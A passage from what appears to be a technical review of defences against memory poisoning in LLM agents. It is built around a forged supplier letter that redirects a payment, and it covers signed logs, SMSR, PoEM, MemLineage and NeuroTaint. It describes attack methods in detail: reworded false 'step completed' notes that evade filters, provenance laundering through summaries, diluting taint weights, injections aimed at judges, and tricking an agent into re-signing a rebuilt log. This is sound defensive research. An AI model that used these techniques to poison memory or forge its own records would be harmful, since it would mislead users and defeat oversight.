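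The claims about hallucination and fabrication depend on replacing the language model with formal deduction, not on the blockchain, and Wright rejects trained statistical models as the core of an agent. An ordinary LLM agent that anchored its memory could still save the note about account B. The automaton could also derive the wrong account number, by valid steps, if someone committed the forged letter as a fact. Wright's rule that a new statement must not contradict anything it derives from wouldn't catch this, because the letter's claim doesn't derive from the entry about account A. He accepts that errors stay in the record permanently and that corrections have to be new statements referring to the old ones.

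Wright presents a formal design. Neither the abstract nor the conclusion reports a working implementation or a test against attackers, so the security claims depend on whether the definitions are sound.

### Keeping the key away from the agent

The harness should do the checking, because a model can't do it reliably. Computing one SHA-256 hash takes over a thousand exact operations, and a single mistake changes the result completely. A model can call a program to do the arithmetic, but it still has to request the check, read the result and act on it, and injected text can interfere at each step. A poisoned entry could include a false statement that it had already passed. Code in the harness can verify entries before any of them reach the prompt.

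Signing is a harder problem because a coding agent with shell access can run commands on the user's computer, often with the user's permissions. If the log and the signing key are both ordinary files there, the agent can read the key and write to the log. An attacker could write in a document that entry 3 contains an error, and that the maintenance procedure is to correct the entry, rebuild the hashes and sign the new root. If the model followed those instructions, the agent would forge its own history without any malicious software. This is an inference from how such agents work, and it might not be easy to do, since Gadgil and colleagues had difficulty getting agents to overwrite memory files. But Cisco's script also ran as the user, and could have used such a key without any need to trick the model.

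Limiting the agent's memory tools isn't enough. *arcaeon-ledger* can offer an agent just two, one for appending and one for verifying, but an agent that also has a shell can open the file and edit it. The firm needs to divide the work between separate accounts, preferably on separate machines:

- The agent proposes the text of new entries. The account that runs its commands can't write to the log or change the harness's code and settings, and it can't read any signing key.
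- The log writer accepts new entries and has no command for changing old ones.
- The signer holds the checkpoint key. Like a witness, it requires proof that each new root extends the last one it signed, so it would reject a rebuilt log even if an attacker controlled the log writer.
- The checker keeps past checkpoints and can't write to the log.

Only a person should be able to reset the signer, using a login that the agent can't access. If the agent can act as administrator, separate accounts on the same machine offer little protection, so the signer has to be outside that machine.

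### When a check fails

A harness that can't reach a witness may be facing an ordinary outage. It can keep answering questions from entries it has already verified and delay payments until the connection returns. If it treated every outage as a passed check, an attacker could bypass the check by blocking the network.

A log that doesn't match its checkpoint is more serious. The harness should stop using the memory to justify actions, save the log as found along with every checkpoint, and alert a person through a channel the agent doesn't control. *arcaeon-ledger*'s verify command returns an error code for a tampered log, which a harness can use to halt automatically. The harness shouldn't ask the model to repair the log, because the model would have to read the suspect entries, and whoever wrote them might have intended that. No one should sign a new checkpoint for the failed log, since that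 would commit the firm to the altered version.

Returning automatically to the last version that verifies is dangerous. If an attacker damaged one byte of the user's correction in entry 7, the harness might go back to a log in which account B was current, so a person should decide what to restore. Birkholz and colleagues allow a service whose signing key has been compromised to return its log to an earlier point and continue with a new key. A witness can't distinguish such a rollback from an attack, so the people responsible have to authorise it separately.

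The attacker can still stop the agent by damaging a single byte. For the purchasing firm, that probably means a late payment, which is usually easier to fix than a payment to the wrong account.

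## Signed entries: proof of who wrote a memory

A checkpoint commits the firm to everything in the log at that moment, including any entry an intruder added earlier. To keep such an entry out of the agent's prompt, the harness needs evidence of who wrote it.

### Signatures and keyed hashes

A digital signature uses two keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and hands out the public key. A program computes the signature from the private key and the text, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the text. *Digital Signatures*, an overview by the US standards agency NIST, says a signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. The first assurance holds only if the private key stays secret, and NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) says the security of the whole system depends on that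 secrecy. Strictly, a valid signature proves only that someone with the private key signed these exact bytes.

HMAC, a keyed hash, is a message authentication code that uses one secret key both to make a tag and to check it:

HMAC(K, M) = H((K₀ ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K₀ ⊕ ipad) ‖ M))

M is the message, K₀ is the key K adjusted to a fixed length, ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, and ipad and opad are fixed patterns. The formula hashes twice because, with SHA-256, someone who knows H(K ‖ M) can compute the hash of certain longer messages that begin with M, without knowing K. The outer hash prevents this.

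HMAC is fast and suits a single service that both writes and checks entries. But anyone who can check a tag can also make one. Sönmez Turan and Brandão (2024), in *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*, note that HMAC's assurance therefore doesn't transfer to third parties, whereas a signature's does. If the user and the purchasing agent share a key, a tag can't show an auditor which of them wrote the entry. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same limit among agents that pass tasks to one another. A valid tag showed that some holder of the shared key had made the request, but not that the request stayed within what the person who started the task had authorised.

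### Writer, source and endorser

The writer of an entry is the principal (a user, agent, tool or service) that produced its text. The source is where the content came from. An endorser is someone who vouches for it. When a business owner signs a payment order, one person often fills all these roles, but an agent's notes separate them:

| Entry | Writer | Source | Endorser |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The supplier takes payment at account A" | User | User | User |
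| "Supplier's account is now B" | Purchasing agent | The letter | Nobody |
| "Clerk phoned the supplier, who confirmed A" | Purchasing agent | The supplier, through the clerk | Clerk |

The agent's signature on the second entry would be correct, because the agent did write it. *MemLineage* (2026), which proposes a way to trace memories, makes the same distinction between who signed an entry and what the entry was derived from. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that rewrites a malicious web page in its own words and saves the result. A signature on that note would confirm that the agent wrote it but would provide no information about the page.

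Agents also lose track of whether anyone has endorsed a claim. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) tested how five small models compress notes marked "(UNVERIFIED)". Depending on the model, 60% to 100% of the compressed notes lacked the marker. Some kept the warning in other words, so these figures are upper limits on how often it was lost. But when two stronger models judged the meaning, all five had dropped the warning far more often than models did in ordinary summaries (10–13%). If the harness then signs a compressed note that has lost its warning, the unverified claim gets a valid signature. A safer design would keep the status in a separate field that only code can set, and sign that field together with the text.

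### SMSR

*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) describes a defence, Signed Memory with Smoothed Retrieval, with one part for each of two attackers. The unsigned attacker can add entries directly to the database, perhaps through a badly configured cloud service, but can't change or delete existing ones. The authenticated attacker is an ordinary user who gets up to t false entries stored through normal conversation. Neither attacker has the secret key.

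The first part is a service on the server that tags each legitimate entry:

τ = HMAC(K, content ‖ session ‖ time)

The harness leaves any entry without a valid tag out of its search, so an attacker's unsigned text never reaches the model, however convincing it is. To get an entry through, the attacker would have to guess a 256-bit tag. Each tag covers only one entry, so the tags don't show whether an entry has been deleted. They also don't cover embeddings or supersession marks.

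Sharma also offers a proof that no fixed filter can guarantee protection by judging content alone, since an attacker can always write fluent, relevant text that passes. The proof assumes the filter accepts all such text. It therefore doesn't rule out a filter that already has the supplier's account number, but a firm with such a filter would have little need for the memory.

The authenticated attacker's entries carry valid tags, so the second part of SMSR is designed to outvote them. The harness retrieves m tagged entries, draws k of them at random, and has the model answer from those k alone. It repeats this n times. A second model labels each answer correct, malicious or neither, and the harness returns an answer with the most common label.

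Suppose the harness retrieves ten entries and draws three. If one of the ten is poisoned, it appears in 30% of draws. With four poisoned entries, the chance that a draw avoids them all is (6 × 5 × 4) / (10 × 9 × 8), or one in six, so about 83% of draws contain at least one. The last column assumes that every such draw produces the attacker's answer:

| Poisoned entries among the ten | Draws containing one or more | Attacker wins a majority of five draws |
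|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 16% |
| 2 | 53% | 56% |
| 3 | 71% | 85% |
| 4 | 83% | 96% |

With two or more poisoned entries, the vote does worse than a single draw. Taking a majority makes the more likely result even more likely, so it helps only while most draws are clean.

Sharma's certificate, a guaranteed upper limit on the attacker's chances, is the same calculation in general form. With t poisoned entries among the m retrieved, a draw is clean with probability

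p = C(m − t, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The attacker then succeeds with probability at most

δ = Σ C(n, i) (1 − p)ⁱ pⁿ⁻ⁱ

with i running from the smallest majority to n. For m = 20, k = 5, n = 5 and one poisoned entry, δ is 10.4%. To keep it below about 10%, the harness has to retrieve roughly 19 entries for every poisoned one it expects: 21 for one, 39 for two and 57 for three. The operator therefore needs some other way to limit t, such as a quota on how much each user can write.

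The certificate's proof is based on majority votes, but the procedure returns the most common of three labels, which may not have a majority. Five answers can split two, two and one, and the attacker might win that tie with only two contaminated draws. Requiring a strict majority, and giving no answer without one, would fix this.

### How well SMSR worked

Sharma tested SMSR on 15 questions about the policies of a fictional company, using Claude Haiku 4.5 both to answer and to judge.

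| How the false entries got in | False entries | Entries retrieved | No defence | Tags only | Tags and vote | Certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly into the database | 1 or 3 | 11 or 13 | 93–100% | 0% | 0% | |
| Tagged, planted by the researcher | 1 | 11 | 93% | 100% | 37.8% | 41.5% |
| Tagged, planted by the researcher | 3 | 13 | 93% | 93% | 92.7% | 94.5% |
| Tagged, planted by the researcher | 1 | 20 | | | 8.0% | 10.4% |
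| Tagged, written by the agent during the attack | 1 | 20 | 65.3% | | 5.3% | 10.4% |

(The figures for no defence and for tags only come from 15 trials each, except the 65.3%, which comes from 150.)

The tags worked perfectly against the attacker who bypassed the normal way of writing to memory and had no effect on the one who used it. The last row is closest to the supplier's letter, because the agent wrote the false entry, as in the MINJA attack, and its own service tagged it. The drop from 65.3% to 5.3% is good evidence that the vote can help against a single false entry, but weaker evidence about real deployments, because the "production-scale" store held 20 genuine entries and the vote had almost no effect against three false ones in the smaller store.

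The vote also takes ten model calls per question instead of one, and accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90% to 85%. A-MemGuard, an earlier defence that compares the model's answers with and without memory, did about as well in the 20-entry store, with an attack success rate of 3.8%, but it provides no certificate.

For the purchasing agent, the vote would probably stop the fraud by stopping the payment. If only one of 20 entries names account A and one names account B, about 55% of five-entry draws contain neither, so the most common answer would be "I don't know". That outcome counts as a successful defence under Sharma's attack success rate.

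The judge is a harder problem because it was given a known correct answer and a known malicious one for each test question. At the firm, a judge could label account B malicious only if it already knew the supplier's real account, which would make the vote unnecessary. The judge could instead group answers that mean the same thing and leave the choice to the vote. Some grouping is necessary because false answers tend to repeat one specific claim, while "I don't know" can be worded many ways. With the same answers from a single run over the 15 questions, the attacker won 93.3% of votes that counted identical strings and 13.3% of votes that counted the judge's labels.

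### Authenticated prompts and context

A signature on one note doesn't show what request led to it or the order of events. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) describes a system that records both. An agent signs each instruction together with its policy, the signature of the instruction it came from, and the user's original request. When the agent turns "analyse the sales data" into "open this file", the new instruction keeps every prohibition from the old one and may add more. The receiving tool checks the signature and the policy before it acts.

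The agent's working memory, which they call context, belongs to one principal and grows as a hash chain:

Hₙ₊₁ = SHA-256(Hₙ ‖ σ ‖ result)

Here σ is the signature on the request that authorised the step, and the result is what the tool returned. If an attacker inserts "User has admin role" into the history without an authorised request, the chain no longer matches. A sequence number stops an attacker from reusing an old request. The context can also hold signed proof that a required step, such as removing names from customer data, was completed.

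Rajagopalan and Rao report 100% detection, no false alarms and 1.8% overhead across six categories of attack, which they call exhaustive. They name one representative attack for each category but don't say how many attempts they made. They plan to release the full evaluation in appendices if the paper is accepted, so readers can't yet verify these figures. Their proofs about inherited prohibitions are more convincing, because they follow directly from how the system combines policies.

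Their defences are poorly suited to catching the forged letter. The agent reads it through an authorised request to the email tool, so the letter enters the chain as a genuine result. The user asked the agent to pay the supplier, so an optional check that compares each step with the original request would detect little wrong. Rajagopalan and Rao say that their methods neither verify intent nor prevent misuse of legitimate permissions.

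### Proof-of-Execution Memory

Some false memories are about the agent's own past actions. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) introduced FARMA, an attack that plants false records of a completed safety step so that the agent skips it. The same paper proposed SENTINEL, a defence that checks for suspicious wording. In *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, Rahman and Kim (2026) had a language model reword the notes to avoid SENTINEL's warning signs. For all three models they attacked, the first batch of eight reworded notes included one that worked. Some were as plain as "Source X01 has been processed previously."

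The PoEM defence does not rely on a memory's wording. The code that carries out actions keeps a separate ledger and adds a record only after a safety step has run. Each record names the step and its subject, and has an HMAC that also covers the previous record's HMAC, which links the records in a chain. When the agent proposes to skip a step, the harness verifies the chain and looks for a record of that step for that subject. If there isn't one, the harness runs the step.

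Rahman and Kim tested this in three scenarios: adding a medical record, answering a question and completing a purchase. An attack succeeded if the planted notes made the agent skip a step it otherwise performed. The results below are for the reworded notes, and each attack figure comes from 300 trials.

| Defence | Attack success, GPT-4o | Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B | Legitimate skips preserved, GPT-4o |
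|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44% | 100% |
| SENTINEL | 99% | 43% | 67% |
| Accept only signed notes | 99% | 44% | 100% |
| Always run the step | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PoEM | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Signing made no difference because the attacker controlled a plugin with permission to write to memory, so its notes carried valid signatures. Rahman and Kim modelled this baseline on SMSR's tags but left out its vote, so the result doesn't show that SMSR as a whole would fail. They also conclude that the threat grows with a model's ability, because GPT-4o followed the hints more reliably than Llama did. All the models they tested date from 2024, so it's unclear whether this holds for current ones.

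PoEM also blocked three attacks designed against it: a ledger record forged without the key, a genuine record for a different subject, and a note claiming that the source was exempt from checking. With 1,000 records, the check took about 1.5 milliseconds.

PoEM protects only the decisions that the developer connects to it. "Supplier's account is now B" isn't a claim that the agent has done something, so the harness would have nothing to look up. The firm could require a step called "confirm the account with the supplier" before every payment. A false note saying that someone had already confirmed B would then fail. But if the ledger records the confirmation under the supplier's name and not the account number, last year's confirmation of A would let the agent skip the check for B. Rahman and Kim acknowledge a related weakness, which is that a record lets the agent skip a step indefinitely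 unless the developer makes the record expire. The ledger also can't show that a step was done well. If the agent "confirms" account B by calling the phone number in the forged letter, PoEM will still record that the step was done.

### From a valid signature to a trustworthy memory

It is tempting to treat a signed memory as a trustworthy one. Spelled out, the argument for doing so is:

1. The entry has a valid signature.
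2. A valid signature shows that a holder of the key signed these exact bytes.
3. Only the legitimate writer holds the key.
4. What the legitimate writer signs is true.
5. Therefore the entry is true.

For the note about account B, code can check premise 1. Premise 2 rests on well-tested cryptography, provided the encoding is unambiguous. A careful firm can make premise 3 hold by protecting its keys. Premise 4 is false because the purchasing agent, though it is the legitimate writer and its key is safe, wrote what it read in a forger's letter.

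Even if premise 4 is weakened to say that the agent's notes are usually true, a signature is little evidence that a particular note is true when a forger can choose its occasion and content. A thousand correct notes about delivery dates are little reason to trust the one note that redirects a payment. If the agent's errors were random, the weaker premise would make a signature good evidence, though not proof. A person's signature on a contract is also evidence partly because the person could have refused to sign, whereas a harness signs every note automatically, without any judgement of its content.

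Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested checks that run outside the model. The checks rejected all 750 records that were forged, altered, replayed or unsigned. But in 31 of 42 other trials, an intermediary with a valid token, which limited the files it could affect, got the agent to delete files within that limit. Leong cautions that because such checks give the same result every time, the 750 rejections show only that they work as designed, not how well they would resist an attacker who adapts.

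Defenders of signing can accept all this because they don't need premise 4. Signatures still exclude entries that bypassed the normal write process, and Sharma's tags cut the success rate of those attacks from at least 93% to zero. A script like Cisco's could overwrite the memory files, but the harness would ignore the changes as long as the script couldn't reach the key or the signing service.

Signatures also make writers accountable if each principal has its own key. When a plugin turns out to be malicious, the firm can revoke its key and find everything it signed. If the user signs with a key on a phone that the agent can't access, the agent can't produce an entry in the user's name, which gives the own-records rule that Fei and colleagues proposed a reliable basis. SMSR uses a single server key, so its tag shows only that the service accepted the entry, though an investigator could use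 the session number to trace the entry to day 9.

The supplier's own signature would be the most useful one for catching the forged letter. If the firm had obtained the supplier's public key when they first did business, the harness could use it to check any letter about a change of account, and the forger's letter would fail the check. This works only if suppliers sign their letters and the harness treats an unsigned letter as unconfirmed, however official it looks.

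## Lineage: tracing a memory back to its sources

If the supplier doesn't sign its letters, the only signature behind the day 9 note is the purchasing agent's. To trace the note back to the letter, the firm needs the note's lineage, which is the recorded chain of earlier entries and sources the agent derived it from.

### Laundering by self-summary

An agent launders untrusted content when it turns that content into an entry that looks trusted. On day 9, the agent did this by restating the letter in its own words and honestly signing the note. By day 30, the note looked just like one the agent might have written after hearing the news from the user.

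The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) uses "provenance loss" for the first half of this process, in which a memory loses the record of its source. Laundering follows when the memory appears to have a stronger role than its source justifies. The wording of the claim may be unchanged, so a check that reads only the retrieved text can't recover the missing source record.

How often this happens depends on how the agent writes its memories. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave six small open models observations that included planted text and asked for helpful memories, without asking the models to keep track of sources. In one example, a web page contained an instruction to resume a certain workflow in future monitor setups, and the saved memory described it as the user's own workflow. In cases adapted from AgentDojo, a benchmark for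 agents that use tools, 95.8% to 100% of the attacks produced a memory that presented outside content as user history, an established procedure or something like a confirmation. This laundering rate was 99% for one model whose memories led to the attacker's action in only 8.3% of cases, so a low attack success rate doesn't mean that the memory is clean.

Xu and colleagues also tried filtering the finished memories for signs of an outside source. On their synthetic cases, the attack success rate stayed at 86.7% for one model and 100% for another, because the summaries no longer contained those signs.

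The harness's own code can also destroy the record of a memory's source. In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) tested nine coding harnesses that summarise long conversations. Five first merge the conversation into one plain text, where only inline labels show who said what. The other four keep the speaker in a separate field. With the same models, planted text that posed as the user's appeared in the summary as a genuine user instruction in 87–100% of runs in the first group and in none in the second. Summarising again didn't restore the source. In pi, one of the five, the same two thirds of summaries carried the false attribution after the first round and after the fifth.

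That attack does involve a forgery. When the planted text wasn't disguised as the user's, pi's summaries attributed it to the user in only 6% of runs, far below the rates Xu and colleagues found. But their measure also counts memories that present outside content as an established procedure. The day 9 note is closer to that, since it doesn't attribute any words to the user.

### What MemLineage records

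Since nobody can recover a source from the finished summary, the harness has to record it when the agent writes the note. In *MemLineage*, Ouyang and Hou describe a memory system from May 2026 that does this. Besides its text, each entry has:

- an identifier, the time of writing and a random value used only once;
- the writer, which can be a user, an agent, a tool or an outside party;
- a hash of the original data and a hash of the prompt at the time of writing;
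- a trust label, where 0 means trusted, 1 derived from trusted entries, 2 derived from untrusted ones and 3 external;
- a list of parents, which are the earlier entries that were in the model's context, with a weight for each.

The writer signs all of these fields together, so an intruder who changes the letter's label from 3 to 0 breaks the signature. The harness then hashes the entry's identifier and signature and adds the result to a Merkle log that follows RFC 6962. It keeps the log's root on the machine that runs the agent, which Ouyang and Hou assume nobody has broken into. A firm that can't assume this would still need an outside party to hold checkpoints.

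The lists of parents form a graph, with an edge from each parent to each entry derived from it. Suppose the agent condenses its notes on day 20 into the summary "Supplier: account B, invoice due day 30." The graph then has an edge from the letter to the day 9 note and another from that note to the summary.

Each edge has a weight between 0 and 1, which estimates how much the parent influenced the new entry. MemLineage offers three ways to set it. Coarse attribution gives a weight of 1 to everything in the context. The second method uses another model to judge the influence. The third adds up the writing model's attention to the parent's text during generation of the new entry, which requires access to the model's internals. Ouyang and Hou give no results for the third method.

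### How an untrusted label spreads

A new entry c gets its label from its parents:

trust(c) = max over p in P(c) of 1[w(p, c) > τ] · trust(p)

P(c) is the set of parents, w(p, c) is the weight of the edge from p to c, and τ is a threshold. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the weight exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. Larger labels are less trusted, so the entry takes the worst label among its strong parents. If the letter has label 3 and a strong edge to the day 9 note, the note also gets label 3, even if the user's trusted statement about account A was in the context too.

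Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label persists along any path of strong edges. The letter starts with an untrusted label. The note has the letter as a strong parent, and the rule takes the maximum, so the note's label is at least as bad. The day 20 summary has the note as a strong parent, so its label is also at least as bad, as is the label of anything the agent later derives from it through a strong edge. The number of sessions in between makes no difference. An attacker can't improve the label by surrounding the letter with trusted material, because adding parents never lowers the maximum.

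The proof depends on every edge being strong. Suppose the judge becomes less confident with each rewriting, and edge k has weight

wₖ = 0.9 × 0.7ᵏ⁻¹

| Step k | Weight | Label survives, τ = 0.10 | Label survives, τ = 0.30 | Label survives, τ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.63 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.44 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | 0.31 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5 | 0.22 | Yes | No | No |

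With a threshold of 0.30, the label survives four steps. The fifth edge weighs about 0.22, which is below the threshold, so the fifth entry counts as trusted even though its content goes back to the letter. With a threshold of 0.50, the label disappears at the third step. Raising the threshold weakens the protection because the rule then requires stronger evidence to pass a warning on. Ouyang and Hou advise choosing the threshold for the longest chain the firm expects. For five steps, that means 0.10 or lower among the values they tried.

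They scripted these weights rather than measuring how a real judge scores a chain of real summaries. The steady decline is therefore an assumption, and it may not hold. Each weight compares an entry with its immediate parent, and a fifth summary could resemble the fourth as closely as the second resembles the first.

### From retrieval to a verdict

When a search returns an entry, the harness checks its signature, then checks that the entry is in the log. If either check fails, the harness drops the entry. Otherwise, it looks up the entry's label and puts the entry into the prompt between markers that contain its identifier and label. Entries with a bad label still reach the model, so the agent can use an untrusted note to answer a question.

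A gate, which is ordinary code, reads the markers when the model requests a sensitive action such as a payment. It doesn't rely on the model's account of which memories it used. The gate finds the entries that match the request's parameters and takes the worst label among them. (An entry whose text imitated a marker could mislead the gate, so the harness has to neutralise such text. The five harnesses that merged their conversations lacked this precaution.)

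The gate returns one of five verdicts. On day 30, the model requests a payment to account B, which appears in the day 9 note:

| Verdict | What the harness does | Effect on the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Carries out the request, if no untrusted entry matches it | Not available, since B comes from the letter |
| Deny | Refuses the request | The invoice stays unpaid |
| Require-User | Waits for the user to decide | The user can check account B with the supplier |
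| Strip-and-Retry | Removes the untrusted entries and asks the model again | The model sees only A and probably pays A |
| Repair-and-Retry | Replaces the untrusted value with one from an authorised source | The harness changes B to A |

The firm's policy determines which of the last four applies. If the letter is genuine, the two retry verdicts are likely to send the money to a closed account. Only Require-User can lead to the right payment whether or not the letter is genuine, and only if the user asks the supplier.

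### What lineage adds to signatures

Ouyang and Hou first compared three set-ups in a deterministic test, in which a program supplied the attack text and simulated the agent. The signature-only baseline signs every entry and checks that it is in the Merkle log, but doesn't check its lineage.

| Attack | No defence | Signatures only | MemLineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry from an unregistered writer that takes effect on a certain cue | Succeeds | Blocked | Blocked |
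| False record of past experience, signed with the agent's key | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |
| Agent's own summary of untrusted text | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |

The baseline stops the first attack because the entry has no valid signature. In the other two, the agent's key signed the entry. The third, the supplier's case, shows what lineage adds.

The test is less informative about how well MemLineage would resist a real attacker. Each cell was one scripted outcome, and every edge had a weight of 1, so no judge could make a mistake. Repeating the test 1,000 times gave identical files, which confirms that the software is deterministic but tested no new attacks.

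Small tests with live models had similar results. In the first, the agent summarised an outside vendor document in one session and retrieved only the summary in the next. The attack counted as successful if the agent then tried to send an email and the harness allowed it. In the second, Ouyang and Hou placed the gate between a model and AgentDojo's banking tools, and tested three user tasks with two injected goals each.

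| Test | Trials | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, MemLineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor document, gpt-5.3-codex | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Vendor document, gpt-5.4-mini | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Vendor document, gpt-5.2 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| AgentDojo banking | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| AgentDojo banking, vulnerable agent | 6 | 6 | 0 |

For gpt-5.3-codex, the fall from 25% to zero is a difference of five successful attacks. Given the sample size, the true success rate could be as low as 11% without a defence and as high as 16% with MemLineage. gpt-5.2 never requested the email, so its results provide no evidence for the defence.

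In the last row, the agent treated workflow records in tool output as trusted instructions, which is why every undefended attack succeeded. Ouyang and Hou call this a stress test and don't suggest that firms run agents this way. AgentDojo has no memory that lasts between sessions. The gate used the correct bill details from the benchmark's own answers as its trusted source. Both AgentDojo rows therefore test whether the gate works when it has the right labels, not whether MemLineage can produce them.

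With the vulnerable agent, Deny stopped all six attacks by refusing the attacker's payments, but the agent finished only two of the six user tasks. With Strip-and-Retry it finished four, though the gate blocked 31 requests because the model kept returning to the same instruction. With Repair-and-Retry it also finished four, and the gate blocked four requests and corrected four. Verifying and labelling eight retrieved entries took about 0.7 milliseconds, and writing one entry took about 0.2 milliseconds. These times exclude the judge, which would add a model call to each write.

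### Missing parents and weak edges

If an entry has no strong parent, the rule labels it trusted. Ouyang and Hou reason that the rule shouldn't invent an untrusted ancestor without evidence. However, this also gives an attacker a goal, which is to make the evidence disappear. They tested three ways of doing so, for an attacker who knows the design:

- **Omitting the parent.** The agent writes the note without the harness connecting it to the letter.
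- **Diluting the edge.** The letter's weight falls to 0.20, below a threshold of 0.30, while trusted parents keep strong edges. (At a weight of 0.50, the gate blocked the action.)
- **Repeating the paraphrase.** The label disappears at the fifth step, as in the example above.

In all three cases, the sensitive action went ahead. These were again single scripted runs, so they show that the gaps exist but not how easily an attacker could exploit them with a live model.

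The first gap could occur without an attack. By default, the harness stores the results of the latest retrieval and treats them as the parents of the next entry. Suppose the purchasing agent retrieves the letter, then retrieves its existing entries about the supplier, and then writes its note. On a literal reading of the design, the second retrieval replaces the first, so the letter is no longer a candidate parent. The note would then get its label from the user's statement about account A.

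In the scripted tests, stricter settings closed all three gaps. The harness can refuse sensitive actions that rest on an entry with no parents, set the threshold to zero so that any positive weight counts, or lower it for long chains of summaries. The first setting can also block legitimate actions. The user's original statement about account A has no parents, so the harness would refuse to pay A until the user confirmed the statement again or linked it to a trusted parent. This setting blocked one of four harmless tasks in a check, and the other two settings blocked none.

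The judge is another weak point, because it has to read the attacker's text to estimate that text's influence. A line in the letter could instruct the judge to give the letter a low score. MemLineage places the text inside a structured data format, instructs the judge to treat it as data, and shows it at most 20 candidates, each cut to 2,000 characters. These measures make an injection harder, but Ouyang and Hou acknowledge that some risk remains. The character limit may also cause the judge to miss a source. If the account number came later in a long document, the judge would compare the note with text that doesn't contain the number and might give the document a low score.

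The software seems to handle errors backwards. If the judge times out or the connection fails, it returns a low weight, which the paper describes as the safe choice. Under the propagation rule, a low weight drops the warning, and an entry with no other strong parent becomes trusted. A brief outage could therefore let the letter's content pass as trusted without any effort from the forger. Returning a weight of 1 would fix this but cause some false warnings.

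An attacker may also pass text through a trusted tool or fake agreement between sources. To counter this, *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* ties authority to an entry's origin instead of its lineage, an approach covered in the next section.

### The cost of tainting everything

A firm can avoid the judge by using coarse attribution, which counts everything in the context as a strong parent, because an injection can't lower a weight that code has fixed at 1. But harmless entries also pick up the label. Suppose the forged letter is in the context when the user says that deliveries should go to a new warehouse. The agent's note about the warehouse gets label 3, although the letter had nothing to do with it. Anything derived from that note gets the same label, so a growing share of the memory may become unusable for sensitive actions.

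Coarse taint at the gate is stricter still, refusing every sensitive action while any untrusted text is in the context, whatever the action's parameters. Ouyang and Hou compared this with their own parameter check in 13 cases that mixed trusted and untrusted material, covering bank transfers, emails, file access and data sent to outside services. Both approaches kept out the attacker's values in all 13. The parameter check completed nine of the legitimate actions, some by substituting a trusted value, while coarse taint completed none.

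The zero was inevitable because every case had untrusted text in the context. On simpler tasks that didn't mix in untrusted text, coarse taint completed all four, the same as MemLineage. A third approach, which withheld stored memories from the later session, blocked the attacks but also all four tasks. An agent that rarely reads outside material might lose little with coarse taint. But the purchasing agent reads letters from suppliers as part of its job, so coarse taint would often prevent it from paying anyone.

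### Influence without copied text

The parameter check has a gap that coarse taint doesn't, because untrusted text can affect whether a payment happens without supplying any part of it. *PerMIT* (2026) gives a counterexample for defences that follow only copied data. The attacker plants "invoice overdue" in one run and "already settled" in another. The agent makes the payment in only one of the runs, and the defence doesn't request confirmation in either.

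A forged reminder could work the same way on the purchasing firm without mentioning a bank account. If it leads the agent to treat a settled invoice as still open, the agent pays the real supplier twice, using an account number and an amount that both come from trusted entries. MemLineage's gate would presumably allow the second payment.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a program that looks for this kind of influence after the fact. It reads the agent's logs and builds a graph of where content came from, including content that passed through memory between sessions. For each sensitive action, it first checks the action's parameters for traces of an untrusted source, looking for exact markers, then shared wording, then similar meaning. If it finds none, it gives a model two versions of the history, one of them with the suspect text replaced by something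 neutral, and has the model judge whether the agent would still have taken the action.

They tested it on TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. Half were designed so that untrusted content would reach or influence a sensitive action. FIDES, an earlier system, treats any path from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool as strong evidence.

| System | Cases found, of 200 | False alarms, of 200 | F1 score |
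|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 16 | 0.928 |
| FIDES | 108 | 106 | 0.522 |

The F1 score combines the share of cases found with the share of alarms that were right. Cai and colleagues built TaintBench around the kinds of influence that NeuroTaint is designed to find, which probably accounts for part of the lead. On the basic version of InjecAgent, an existing benchmark that labels unsafe actions but not their sources, the scores were 0.994 and 0.993.

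The audit added only 0.25 seconds per run on average, but it happens too late to stop the payment on day 30. It could give the firm a path from the payment back to the letter, though that path is open to some of the same doubts as MemLineage's. NeuroTaint's judge predicts what the agent would have done, and its confidence score is the model's own estimate. Ouyang and Hou point out that NeuroTaint doesn't protect its labels cryptographically, so someone able to write to the store could change them. Of the 13 cases NeuroTaint missed, seven were chains in which the agent had reworded the content several times, until too little of the original meaning was left to match.

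## Authority: what a stored memory may be used to do

If the firm can trace the payment back to the letter, it can explain the fraud afterwards. To stop the payment on day 30, the harness also needs a rule about what a note with that history may justify. An entry's authority is what the harness lets it justify, such as an answer, a payment or a change of settings.

Authority differs from truth. If the letter is genuine, the note about account B is true, but a careful firm still wouldn't redirect money because of one unconfirmed letter. If the user mistypes the account number on day 1, that entry is false but still has the user's authority. An agent that refused to act on its user's statements would be useless. Authority also differs from authorship. The purchasing agent can correctly sign both a note based on the letter and one the user dictated, but only the dictated note should be able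 to authorize a payment.

Consolidating memories can erase this difference. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) calls this "authority collapse" and found it across models and consolidation methods, testing seven of each.

### Older rules for untrusted data

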